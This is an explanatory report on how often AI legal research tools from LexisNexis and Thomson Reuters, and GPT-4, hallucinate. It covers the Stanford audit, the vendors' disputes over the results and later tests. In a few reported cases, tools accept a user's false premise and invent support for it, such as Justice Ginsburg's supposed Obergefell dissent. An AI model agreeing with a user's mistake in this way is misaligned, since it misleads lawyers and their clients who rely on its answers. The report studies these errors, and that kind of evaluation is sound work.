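# Hallucination rates of AI legal research tools, and whether lawyers catch the errors

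## How AI legal research works and what counts as a hallucination

AI legal research tools answer legal questions in prose and cite legal sources. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of the Westlaw database), the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States, both released such tools in late 2023. The tools use large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in training and sometimes produce false statements worded as confidently as true ones, usually called hallucinations. Lawyers learned the term in 2023, when a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated.

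LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters said that their tools avoided hallucinations because they draw on real legal databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested three of the tools and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis maintained that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. Both claims can be true because LexisNexis and the researchers use the word "hallucination" differently.

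### How a US lawyer uses authority

American courts expect lawyers to support statements of law with authority, meaning a constitution, statute, regulation, court rule or earlier court decision. Judges make much of the law in their written opinions, which later judges build on. Lawyers use case citations to show where these opinions can be found. In "Obergefell v. Hodges, 576 U.S. 644 (2015)", the parties' names come first, then the volume number (576), the abbreviation for the reporter, or published series of decisions ("U.S."), the case's first page (644) and the year. A lawyer who relies on a particular passage adds a pincite, the exact page that contains it, so "572 U.S. 639, 642" refers to page 642 of a case that starts on page 639. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a database number such as "2019 WL 1396975", where "WL" stands for Westlaw.

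Later courts have to follow only an opinion's holding, which is what the court decided on the legal question before it. The opinion also contains the facts, both parties' arguments, background remarks, an account of the lower court's ruling (which the opinion may reverse), and sometimes a dissent by judges who lost the vote. A sentence taken from one of these other parts can state the opposite of the law.

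Courts are also ranked. Federal trial courts, called district courts, must follow the court of appeals for their region, or circuit, and both must follow the US Supreme Court. A small panel of judges decides most cases in a court of appeals, but the court can rehear a case "en banc", with a much larger group of judges, and overrule the panel. Each state has its own court hierarchy, and its highest court has final authority over that state's law but cannot reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law. A decision from another circuit or state may persuade a judge but is not binding.

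Decisions can also lose their authority. A higher court can reverse a ruling on appeal, a later court can overrule the principle behind it, or a legislature can rewrite the statute it interpreted. In 2022, the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs* overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and with it the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. An opinion's text doesn't change when it is overruled, so lawyers look up each case in a citator, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Westlaw's KeyCite, which tracks how later courts have treated it. A KeyCite red flag marks a case that is no longer good law on at least one point.

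### From the question to the answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds documents, and the model then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare the difference to that between a closed-book and an open-book exam. Errors can enter at the user's query, the search, the selection of documents or the writing.

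Some errors begin with the query. A user may include a false premise, and the model may accept it. One test question presumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that established a right to same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright, according to *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's plain-language account of the study. The tools mostly handled false premises well, however. The wording of a query can also obscure the legal issue. A bar exam question asked whether a judge should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful-death suit after a plane crash. The reál issue was negligence, but the same tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

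The software searches the database for text that matches the query, comparing both words and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In law, similar wording is a poor guide to relevance. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Magesh and colleagues also asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case by another judge. They suspect that the plaintiff's name and the nine appearances of the word "judge" in a short court order were enough to produce the match.

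Next the system ranks the search results and passes some of the text to the model. This text can include sources from the wrong court or under the wrong statute. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. The excerpt that reached the model may have left out the part that showed the mismatch, or the model may have ignored that part. It is unclear which, because the companies show which documents the search returned but not which passages the model received.

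In the last step, the model writes the answer, and it can misread a good source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, and it attributed this to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The Court had held the opposite. A model may also favor a general rule that appeared often in its training data over an exception in the document it is using. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw adds citations in a second pass and suppresses those to red-flagged cases. If so, a claim drawn from an overruled case would appear without a citation, making the statements most likely to be false harder to spot.

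In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen (2024), LexisNexis's vice president of product management, lists five checkpoints. Four concern how the tool finds and ranks sources: a joint search by words and meaning, a boost for recent material, a ranking that uses Shepard's signals, and a preference for high-value cases and courts. The fifth confirms that the cited cases are real. As she describes them, none compares what the tool writes with what the cited case held.

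### What the vendors promised, and what they meant

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 with the slogan "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the same press release, it wrote more cautiously that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". The two statements are compatible because the slogan covers only linked citations. Wellen wrote in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". She said that no tool could be fully accurate, but that a linked citation would lead to a source document, and that users should review any citation without a link. The "Trustworthy" post of May 2024 is nearly identical but has "verified and reliable" in place of "hallucination-free", so one looks like a revision of the other. In *No Surprises*,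 Wellen (2025) defined a hallucination as an AI-fabricated citation, case or fact that "sounds plausible but isn't real". A real case that fails to support the answer falls outside that definition, unless the misreading counts as an invented fact.

Thomson Reuters made a broader claim, but its meaning is less clear. In a February 2024 podcast interview, one of its executives said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues, who quote the remark, think the speaker meant only fabricated cases, statutes and regulations. The company's own summary, Legal Current's *Podcast Highlights*, makes the milder claim that RAG helps reduce errors. But in Thomson Reuters' *Legal research meets generative AI*, a director of Westlaw product management described hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which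 would cover much more than invented cases, and said that Westlaw avoids them. Magesh and colleagues found that neither company had published clear evidence for its claims.

By August 2024, Thomson Reuters' head of Westlaw product management preferred the word "errors" to "hallucinations". Dahn (2024) explains in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, while customers worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. He expects errors to persist for quite some time and concedes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%. He rates a wrong reference attached to a correct answer as low risk, because a researcher who reviews the cited law will easily detect it. The Stanford researchers, Magesh and colleagues, consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented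 case because they are subtler. The two sides disagree mainly about whether readers will open the source and read it carefully, which testing the software alone cannot settle.

In 2026 both companies talk more about checking. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it designed CoCounsel Legal, its current assistant, so that a lawyer "should be able to verify everything the AI produces" before signing it. The company calls a rebuilt version "fiduciary-grade". According to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, this means among other things that every citation links to a source the lawyer can open. LexisNexis has added markers that flag any citation it cannot verify against its own sources, whether a machine or an attorney wrote it, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé, Adding Agentic Skills, Collaboration Workrooms* (2026). A link to a real source lets a lawyer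 check a sentence, but the sentence may still be false. Thomson Reuters still states in *From authority to insight* that verification by its attorney-editors "prevents fake citations". However, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* judges that most vendors have stopped claiming to be hallucination-free because they know they cannot guarantee it.

### Correctness and groundedness

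Magesh and colleagues judge each response on two criteria, the first of which is correctness. They count a response as correct if it is factually accurate and relevant to the query, even if it answers only part of the question, and as incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information. If the tool declines to answer or gives an irrelevant response, they count that as a refusal.

For correct responses, they then judge groundedness. An answer is grounded if it supports its key propositions with valid references to relevant legal documents. It is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support the proposition or does not apply, and ungrounded if its key propositions have no citation. A hallucination is any response that is incorrect or misgrounded. Only a correct and grounded response counts as accurate. They class refusals and ungrounded answers separately as "incomplete" because these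 contain no false statements, though they leave the lawyer without the authority she was looking for.

Magesh and colleagues use a strict standard. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the system retrieved, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues require governing law, so an answer that accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded. They also score whole answers, so a single false statement makes the whole answer count as wrong. If an answer makes 20 statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the answer has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). Long answers therefore score worse than short ones with the same error rate per statement, and a rate per answer measures something different from a rate per citation.

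Under this definition, a tool can link only to real cases and still hallucinate. Lexis+ AI presented the undue burden test as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case exists, no court has overturned it, and Shepard's gave it a positive symbol. But the answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing *Casey*, which had been overruled. Magesh and colleagues point out that under the narrow definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer would count as hallucination-free. Lexis+ AI may not always have met even the narrow definition, since they mention a 2024 report of it citing cases from 2025.

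### Five kinds of citation error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted bad citations from real court filings into five kinds.

- A non-existent citation leads to no case at all. A plaintiff in Nevada who had no lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and there is no such decision.
- A mismatched name joins the name of one real case to the reference of another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
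- An incorrect pincite names the right case and the wrong page. (The court example here is a weak one, since the lawyer in it had given no pincite at all.)
- A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that the opinion does not contain, as a plaintiff in Colorado did with the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO*.
- Content misrepresentation cites a real case for something it does not support. A defense lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about identifying defamatory words, on which the opinion is silent.

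A single citation can contain several of these errors. A database search quickly exposes a missing case or a wrong name, but checking a pincite or a quotation requires the text of the opinion, and detecting a misrepresentation requires someone to read the opinion and understand the law. LexisNexis uses similar categories for a warning that it plans to place on court decisions containing unverifiable citations. Its list, as given in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), includes fictional citations, fictional case names on real but unrelated citations, and fictional quotations.

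Magesh and colleagues illustrate their labels with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which it does under *Obergefell*. The table applies both schemes to four possible answers.

| Answer | Label under Magesh and colleagues | Label under Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015) | Correct and grounded: accurate | No error |
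| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966) | Correct but misgrounded: hallucination | Content misrepresentation |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded: incomplete | No citation to classify |
| No such right exists, with no citation | Incorrect: hallucination | No citation to classify |

*Miranda* is the decision behind the warnings that American police give suspects before questioning. The citation has the correct name, volume and page, and a link to it would work, but the case has nothing to do with marriage. A reader who already believes the answer has little reason to open it. The five-part scheme covers only citations, so it has no category for the bottom row, a false statement of law that cites nothing. Conversely, if an answer cited *Obergefell* with a pincite three pages off, Liu and colleagues would record an error, but it would probably not count as one under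 the Stanford rubric, because the case supports the claim.

Even within one scheme, researchers can count hallucinations narrowly or broadly. Liu and colleagues counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names when they measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate, and they call the result a conservative lower bound.

### Whether the authority licenses the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that evaluators should check whether the law licenses the speaker to make each consequential claim. They write this "warrant" as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the status that the answer gives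 it. For example, the answer must not present a dissent as a ruling.

In one example, a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals. The answer is wrong because the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same answer and citation could be right in a case against a private opponent, so a test for hallucination has to consider the context of the question.

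Magesh and colleagues would presumably have marked that answer as incorrect, so the example does not show a failure that their audit was bound to miss. The criticism applies more to automated benchmarks that check only whether a citation exists or is on topic. The proposal does grade support in more detail than the audit, with separate labels for a source that backs only part of a claim and for a point on which the law is unsettled. It also scores how the tool responded, whether by answering, narrowing the answer, asking for a missing fact, warning, correcting a false premise or abstaining. The type of response matters because a tool that refused every question would make no unwarranted claims but would be useless.

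So far the evidence for the scheme is limited. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and 18 answers by hand, which yielded 42 claim-authority pairs, and they chose the prompts so that real, on-topic citations would mislead. The exercise shows that annotators could apply the labels, but it doesn't measure how often commercial tools fail. Applying the labels at scale would also be expensive. Another language model could propose them cheaply, but it is prone to the same mistakes as the system under test, and an expert would still need to confirm the labels for high-risk claims.

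## The Stanford audit of Lexis and Westlaw tools

Magesh and colleagues built on a study by Dahl and colleagues (2024), who found that general-purpose language models hallucinated between 58% and 82% of the time on average when asked legal questions. Dahl and colleagues checked the answers against an external database, which allowed a larger sample but did not show whether the sources a model cited supported its answer. None of the models searched a legal database before answering. Magesh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, tested three tools that did: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model on which the Westlaw tool appears to run.

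### The questions and the grading

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them with an open-science repository on March 22, 2024, before running them. Registration stops researchers from picking questions after seeing which ones the tools get wrong. They had tried only one beforehand, a question about the undue burden test for abortion restrictions.

Eighty of the audit's 202 questions covered general law. Twenty of these came from a bar exam practice book. One asked whether Arnold was guilty of attempted arson for trying to burn down his own warehouse, which he wrongly believed was arson. Others asked for a well-known rule, such as the four fair use factors, or how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one. Another 70 questions depended on place or time: points on which the federal circuits disagree, recent changes in the law, and the local rules of particular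 district courts. Twenty-two contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion or what year the court decided the case.

The researchers pasted each question by hand into a new conversation because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access. They ran Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and the Westlaw tool between May 23 and 27. GPT-4 had no database to search. The researchers instructed only GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so that they could compare its answers with those of the legal tools. This instruction may also have led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, so its error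 rate is a rough benchmark.

Three people with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. A fourth, who had only the written criteria and had not seen the first grades, then regraded a random sample of 48 answers. The two sets of grades agreed on 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for a task like this, but disagreement on one answer in seven is substantial compared with a hallucination rate of 17%. When the researchers later added Westlaw, they rechecked every answer they had marked as a hallucination, and the results barely changed.

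The researchers also reworded 15 questions after registering the study, mostly to clarify that questions about local rules referred to the federal court in a district, not the state courts. Leaving those questions out lowers each legal tool's hallucination rate by one or two percentage points and GPT-4's by four.

### How often each tool was wrong

The article's appendix gives the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers for each tool, and the other columns below are calculated from those counts. As before, "incomplete" answers are refusals and answers without citations. "Direct answers" are all answers that aren't incomplete.

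| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

The published figures differ slightly, even within the article. Stanford HAI's press page puts the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate at more than 34%, but 66 out of 202 is 33%. In places, the article's text gives 41% for Westlaw's accuracy, and 19% accurate and 62% incomplete for Ask Practical Law AI. None of these differences affects the ranking.

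The choice of denominator matters much more. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions, or 17%. But Ask Practical Law AI gave only 74 direct answers, so 46% of its direct answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% of the 165 that Lexis+ AI gave. The 17% is the chance that a question will produce a false or misgrounded answer. For a lawyer who already has a cited answer, the share of direct answers that were hallucinated is more relevant, and by that measure Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as unreliable as Lexis+ AI.

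Westlaw's tool looks like less of an improvement on GPT-4 by the same calculation. It hallucinated on 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, but it also left more questions without a full answer. Among direct answers, the hallucination rates were close, at 44% for Westlaw and 47% for GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how far a user could trust the two tools. Lexis+ AI's lower rate was statistically significant.

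The results by type of question show where searching a database helped.

| Type of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General law (80) | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) | 34 (43%) |
| Specific to place or time (70) | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 18 (26%) | 34 (49%) |
| False premise (22) | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) |
| Factual recall (30) | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 4 (13%) | 17 (57%) |

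Magesh and colleagues included the factual-recall questions because earlier work had found general models weak on them, and GPT-4 named the wrong judge for nine out of ten opinions. The legal tools seldom made such mistakes, but often because they didn't answer fully. Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to 14 of the 30 questions, and Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 23.

Access to a legal database did not always reduce hallucinations on questions about basic law. Twenty questions asked for a well-established rule, as a lawyer new to a field might. Lexis+ AI answered all 20 correctly, GPT-4 hallucinated on one without a database, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated on nine. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate, and one false statement was enough to fail a long answer, but the result is hard to attribute to unusual questions.

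### What the errors looked like

The article prints and explains 20 hallucinated answers, which give some idea of what a lawyer would have had to notice. In four of the ten Westlaw examples, the tool stated the opposite of what the court had decided. One concerns *Robers*, the Supreme Court case about collateral for a fraudulent loan. In another, the tool wrote that the Federal Communications Commission's policy on "fleeting expletives" was arbitrary and capricious, which would make it unlawful, although the Supreme Court had held in *FCC v. Fox* that it was not. In a third, the tool attributed a trial court's ruling to the Alaska Supreme Court, which had in fact reversed it in *Chizmar v. Mackie*. The trial court had ruled out damages for the emotional effects of a misdiagnosis where there was no physical injury.

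The tools also attributed litigants' statements and arguments to the court. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the virtual world Second Life, the court noted that the defendant, Linden, had announced that it would recognize users' intellectual property in what they made there. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court had recognized it. In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, the Tenth Circuit rejected a defendant's argument that a federal statute was unconstitutional, but the tool cited the case as having found the statute unconstitutional.

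Some answers presented overruled law as current. One Lexis+ AI answer stated that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It attributed the rule to the California case *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*, in support. A lawyer who confirmed only that *Lopez* existed and was still good law, without reading it, would have missed the mistake. Lexis+ AI also presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as current, citing the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck it down.

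The best-known example of this kind, Lexis+ AI's use of the overruled *Casey* test, came from a trial run before registration, so the results do not include it. But Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake. It cited three Practical Law articles for the test, though all three discuss the reversal of *Casey* and one has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

The fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten appeared in two of the 202 questions, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both. Its answer about his notable opinions was also inconsistent on its face. It credited him with *Luther v. Locke*, then described the case as an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis. A third judge, Brinkema, actually wrote the opinion, and only one later decision outside the same litigation had cited it. A system that searches for documents will usually find some, but Lexis+ AI would have done better here to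 return no results. Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 handled both questions correctly.

The Westlaw tool also invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Magesh and colleagues think the error came from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the tool's search had returned. The article does not give a separate rate for invented cases, so it does not show whether the tools rarely make up cases, as the vendors claim.

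Some of these errors are much easier to spot than others. Westlaw's tool also generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which any American lawyer should recognize as impossible. The *Bragg* and *Lopez* answers look correct until the reader opens the case and finds the right passage.

The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved and assigned one or more likely causes. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while mistakes in reasoning about the documents contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. These causes are partly guesswork, because outsiders cannot see which passages reached the model. If they are about right, Lexis+ AI had most to gain from better search, and Westlaw from more accurate reasoning about the documents.

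Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's. On one question about an outdated time limit for whistleblower claims, Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistaken premise and cited the amended statute.

### Longer answers, more errors

Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words excluding refusals, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) gives this as one reason for Westlaw's poor result, since the Stanford grading penalizes long answers.

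A rough calculation suggests that answer length explains a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same rate of errors per word, the share of its direct answers with at least one error would have risen from 21% to about 31% (1 − 0.79^(350/219)), compared with Westlaw's 44%. This assumes that errors are independent and evenly spread. Length does not help explain the results for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers of the three commercial tools and had the highest error rate when it did answer.

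Longer answers also take more work to verify, because readers have to check each proposition and citation separately. The tool with the most errors gave the longest answers, so its users had the most text to search for mistakes.

### The missing product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Lexis+ AI searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only Practical Law, a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this comparing apples and oranges. It also pointed out that the study quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without saying that he had made it about the Westlaw tool.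 Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge services officer, asked the Westlaw tool the study's question about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent in *Obergefell*, and it correctly replied that she had not dissented.

The two sides explained this differently. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford authors, said the team had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. Emily Colbert, who runs the company's Practical Law business, replied in *AI on Trial: Legal Products and Their Intended Use* that Thomson Reuters had seen the paper in the days before publication, told the researchers they were using the wrong product, and then provided the right one. According to the published article, the team got access only after the first results were out. The accounts differ by a few days at most, and Colbert does not mention the earlier requests in hers.

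She made a better point when she argued that many of Ask Practical Law AI's 128 incomplete answers show the tool working as intended, because Thomson Reuters designed it to decline questions that its guides do not cover. Magesh and colleagues reply that the company marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers across all major practice areas. A narrow database may explain why the tool declines a question, but it is a weaker excuse for the 34 hallucinated answers among the 74 it did give.

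Colbert was confident that a test of the Westlaw tool would produce positive results. The revised study, published on May 30, 2024, addressed the criticism of the original, which had been fair. It reflected worse on Thomson Reuters than the original had, because it found that the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI.

Lambert told the Law360 columnist Steven Lerner that the study "may have put a stain on academics" who do this kind of research, and suggested that programs closer to legal practice would have more credibility. Ho replied that academics should not have to substantiate the vendors' claims, because a single evaluation takes so much work.

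### The vendors' own figures

Thomson Reuters disputed the result. In a reply on the company's blog, Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal testing showed an accuracy rate of approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported the claim on June 10. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford figure was lower because the study included types of questions that the tool rarely or never receives.

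He did not say which types he meant, but the article's counts allow a partial test. He probably meant the 30 factual-recall questions and the 20 that ask how one Supreme Court case treated another. Without those 50, Westlaw's accuracy rises from 42% to 53%, because the tool had declined to answer many of them, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 33% to 37%. If the false-premise questions are removed too, accuracy is 50% and the hallucination rate is 39%. So these questions were not inflating the hallucination rate, and removing them brings accuracy only slightly closer to 90%.

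The remaining questions may still be harder than the ones lawyers usually ask. Magesh and colleagues say they made the set challenging on purpose, because lawyers most need research on difficult and unsettled points, and did not intend their figures to estimate the error rate across all real queries. Only the vendors know what those queries look like. The results refute the claim that searching a legal database had eliminated hallucinations, but they do not establish that a lawyer using Westlaw in 2024 received a bad answer one time in three.

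Differences in grading probably explain much of the rest. Under the Stanford rubric, an answer is incorrect if it contains any false statement, "whether material to the response or not". Thomson Reuters scored answers for overall helpfulness and for the potential harm from inaccuracies. In a Q&A, Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company said that inaccuracies frequently appeared alongside the right answer, and that lawyers could catch them quickly by reading the primary law. It also said that it had traditionally counted only fabrications as hallucinations, and that it rarely saw any. An answer that reached the right conclusion but misdescribed one case could pass Thomson Reuters's test and fail Stanford's.

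This is a reasonable objection, and the study can't resolve it because the researchers didn't measure severity. A reversed Supreme Court holding and a wrong detail each counted as one hallucination. But the rubric was lenient in other respects. Besides accepting partial answers, the researchers counted a citation as support even if the cited document only pointed to another one that made the point. On false-premise questions, a response that nothing relevant had been found could earn full marks. The researchers were strict about citation format, but only ten questions asked for a citation, and Westlaw's tool failed four of them.

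LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said that the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" but gave no figure, according to *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* in Law360, which LexisNexis owns. He told LawNext that the researchers had taken a wider view of what counts as a hallucination and had never contacted the company. LexisNexis still cited the study in an announcement dated June 1, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which said that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Two days earlier, the revised study had added a fairer comparison with Westlaw, in which the accuracy rates were 65% for Lexis+ AI and 42% for Westlaw's tool.

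Neither company published its test questions, answers or grades. The Stanford researchers released a random half of theirs, so anyone who thinks the grading was too harsh can regrade that half. Until Thomson Reuters does the same, its 90% figure deserves less weight than Stanford's 42%, even though the questions behind the 90% may be closer to ordinary use. When Artificial Lawyer asked Thomson Reuters whether it would publish its tests, the company spoke of forming a consortium to develop shared benchmarks. LexisNexis said it was willing to take part.

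### Rates from the spring of 2024

All these figures describe the products as they were between March and May 2024. The tools were changing even during the study, Lexis+ AI most noticeably. LexisNexis released a second-generation version in late April, just after the researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI, and Pfeifer said the new version addressed many of the problems they had found. Both companies have since moved customers to new assistants. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) dates LexisNexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel to August 2025, and advises lawyers to read the study with caution because of these changes.

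Repeating the test on the new products is difficult. Researchers can only test these tools by typing questions into the companies' own systems, so a vendor could correct the particular answers that failed without fixing what caused the errors. The published half of the questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then score well because they had memorized the answers. The researchers withheld the other half so that a future evaluation could use unpublished questions.

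## Tests of newer tools and models in 2025 and 2026

Lawyers have little independent evidence about the research assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters now sell. A brief search found no independent 2026 test of Protégé, CoCounsel or Westlaw's deep-research products on general legal questions. The closest work, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), covers a narrower kind of product, AI surveys that compare the statutes of all 50 states on one topic. Westlaw advertises that its survey tool can "save hours or even days". LexisNexis says its own tool does weeks of research in minutes, but gives few technical details.

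In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one participant said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis AI tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" they are cited for. The participant gave the example of asking a tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might answer that the state's courts disagree and cite a case for one side, but the case turns out not to say that. One lawyer's recollection gives no error rate, but Magesh and colleagues found the same kind of error in 2024, in which a tool cites a real case that does not support its claim.

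The other recent evidence concerns smaller vendors' tools, general models such as ChatGPT, and systems that researchers built themselves.

### The Vals comparison with lawyers

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a comparison of three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI. Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss helped assemble 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers and expected sources. The questions included whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations and what the new thresholds are in a recently amended rule on commodity trading.

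The Vals team sent each question to each product at least three times in the first three weeks of July 2025, without follow-ups. Each question included an instruction on where to look, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question", so the test did not fully measure whether the tools could find the right body of law themselves. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions in writing within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every score of zero.

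The overall score weighted accuracy at 50%, authoritativeness (the relevance and validity of the cited sources) at 40%, and appropriateness (clarity and readiness to share with a client) at 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products' advantage was in authoritativeness, where they averaged six points more than ChatGPT. ChatGPT, which searches the open web by default, had better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information.

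The AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points. The lawyers led by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. They also had fewer scores of zero, and Vals AI attributes part of the lawyers' lower scores to short answers that left out elements of the reference answer. On the Federal Trade Commission question, the lawyers cited the statute and one ruling without explaining the exceptions, and they scored 18% against 80% to 100% for the AI products. The lawyers did better on a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. They saw that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which treated it as a real estate question, scored between 3% and 80%.

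The lawyers' 69% is a modest benchmark. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that they apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Their score therefore reflects unsupervised first answers more than the research a firm would give a client.

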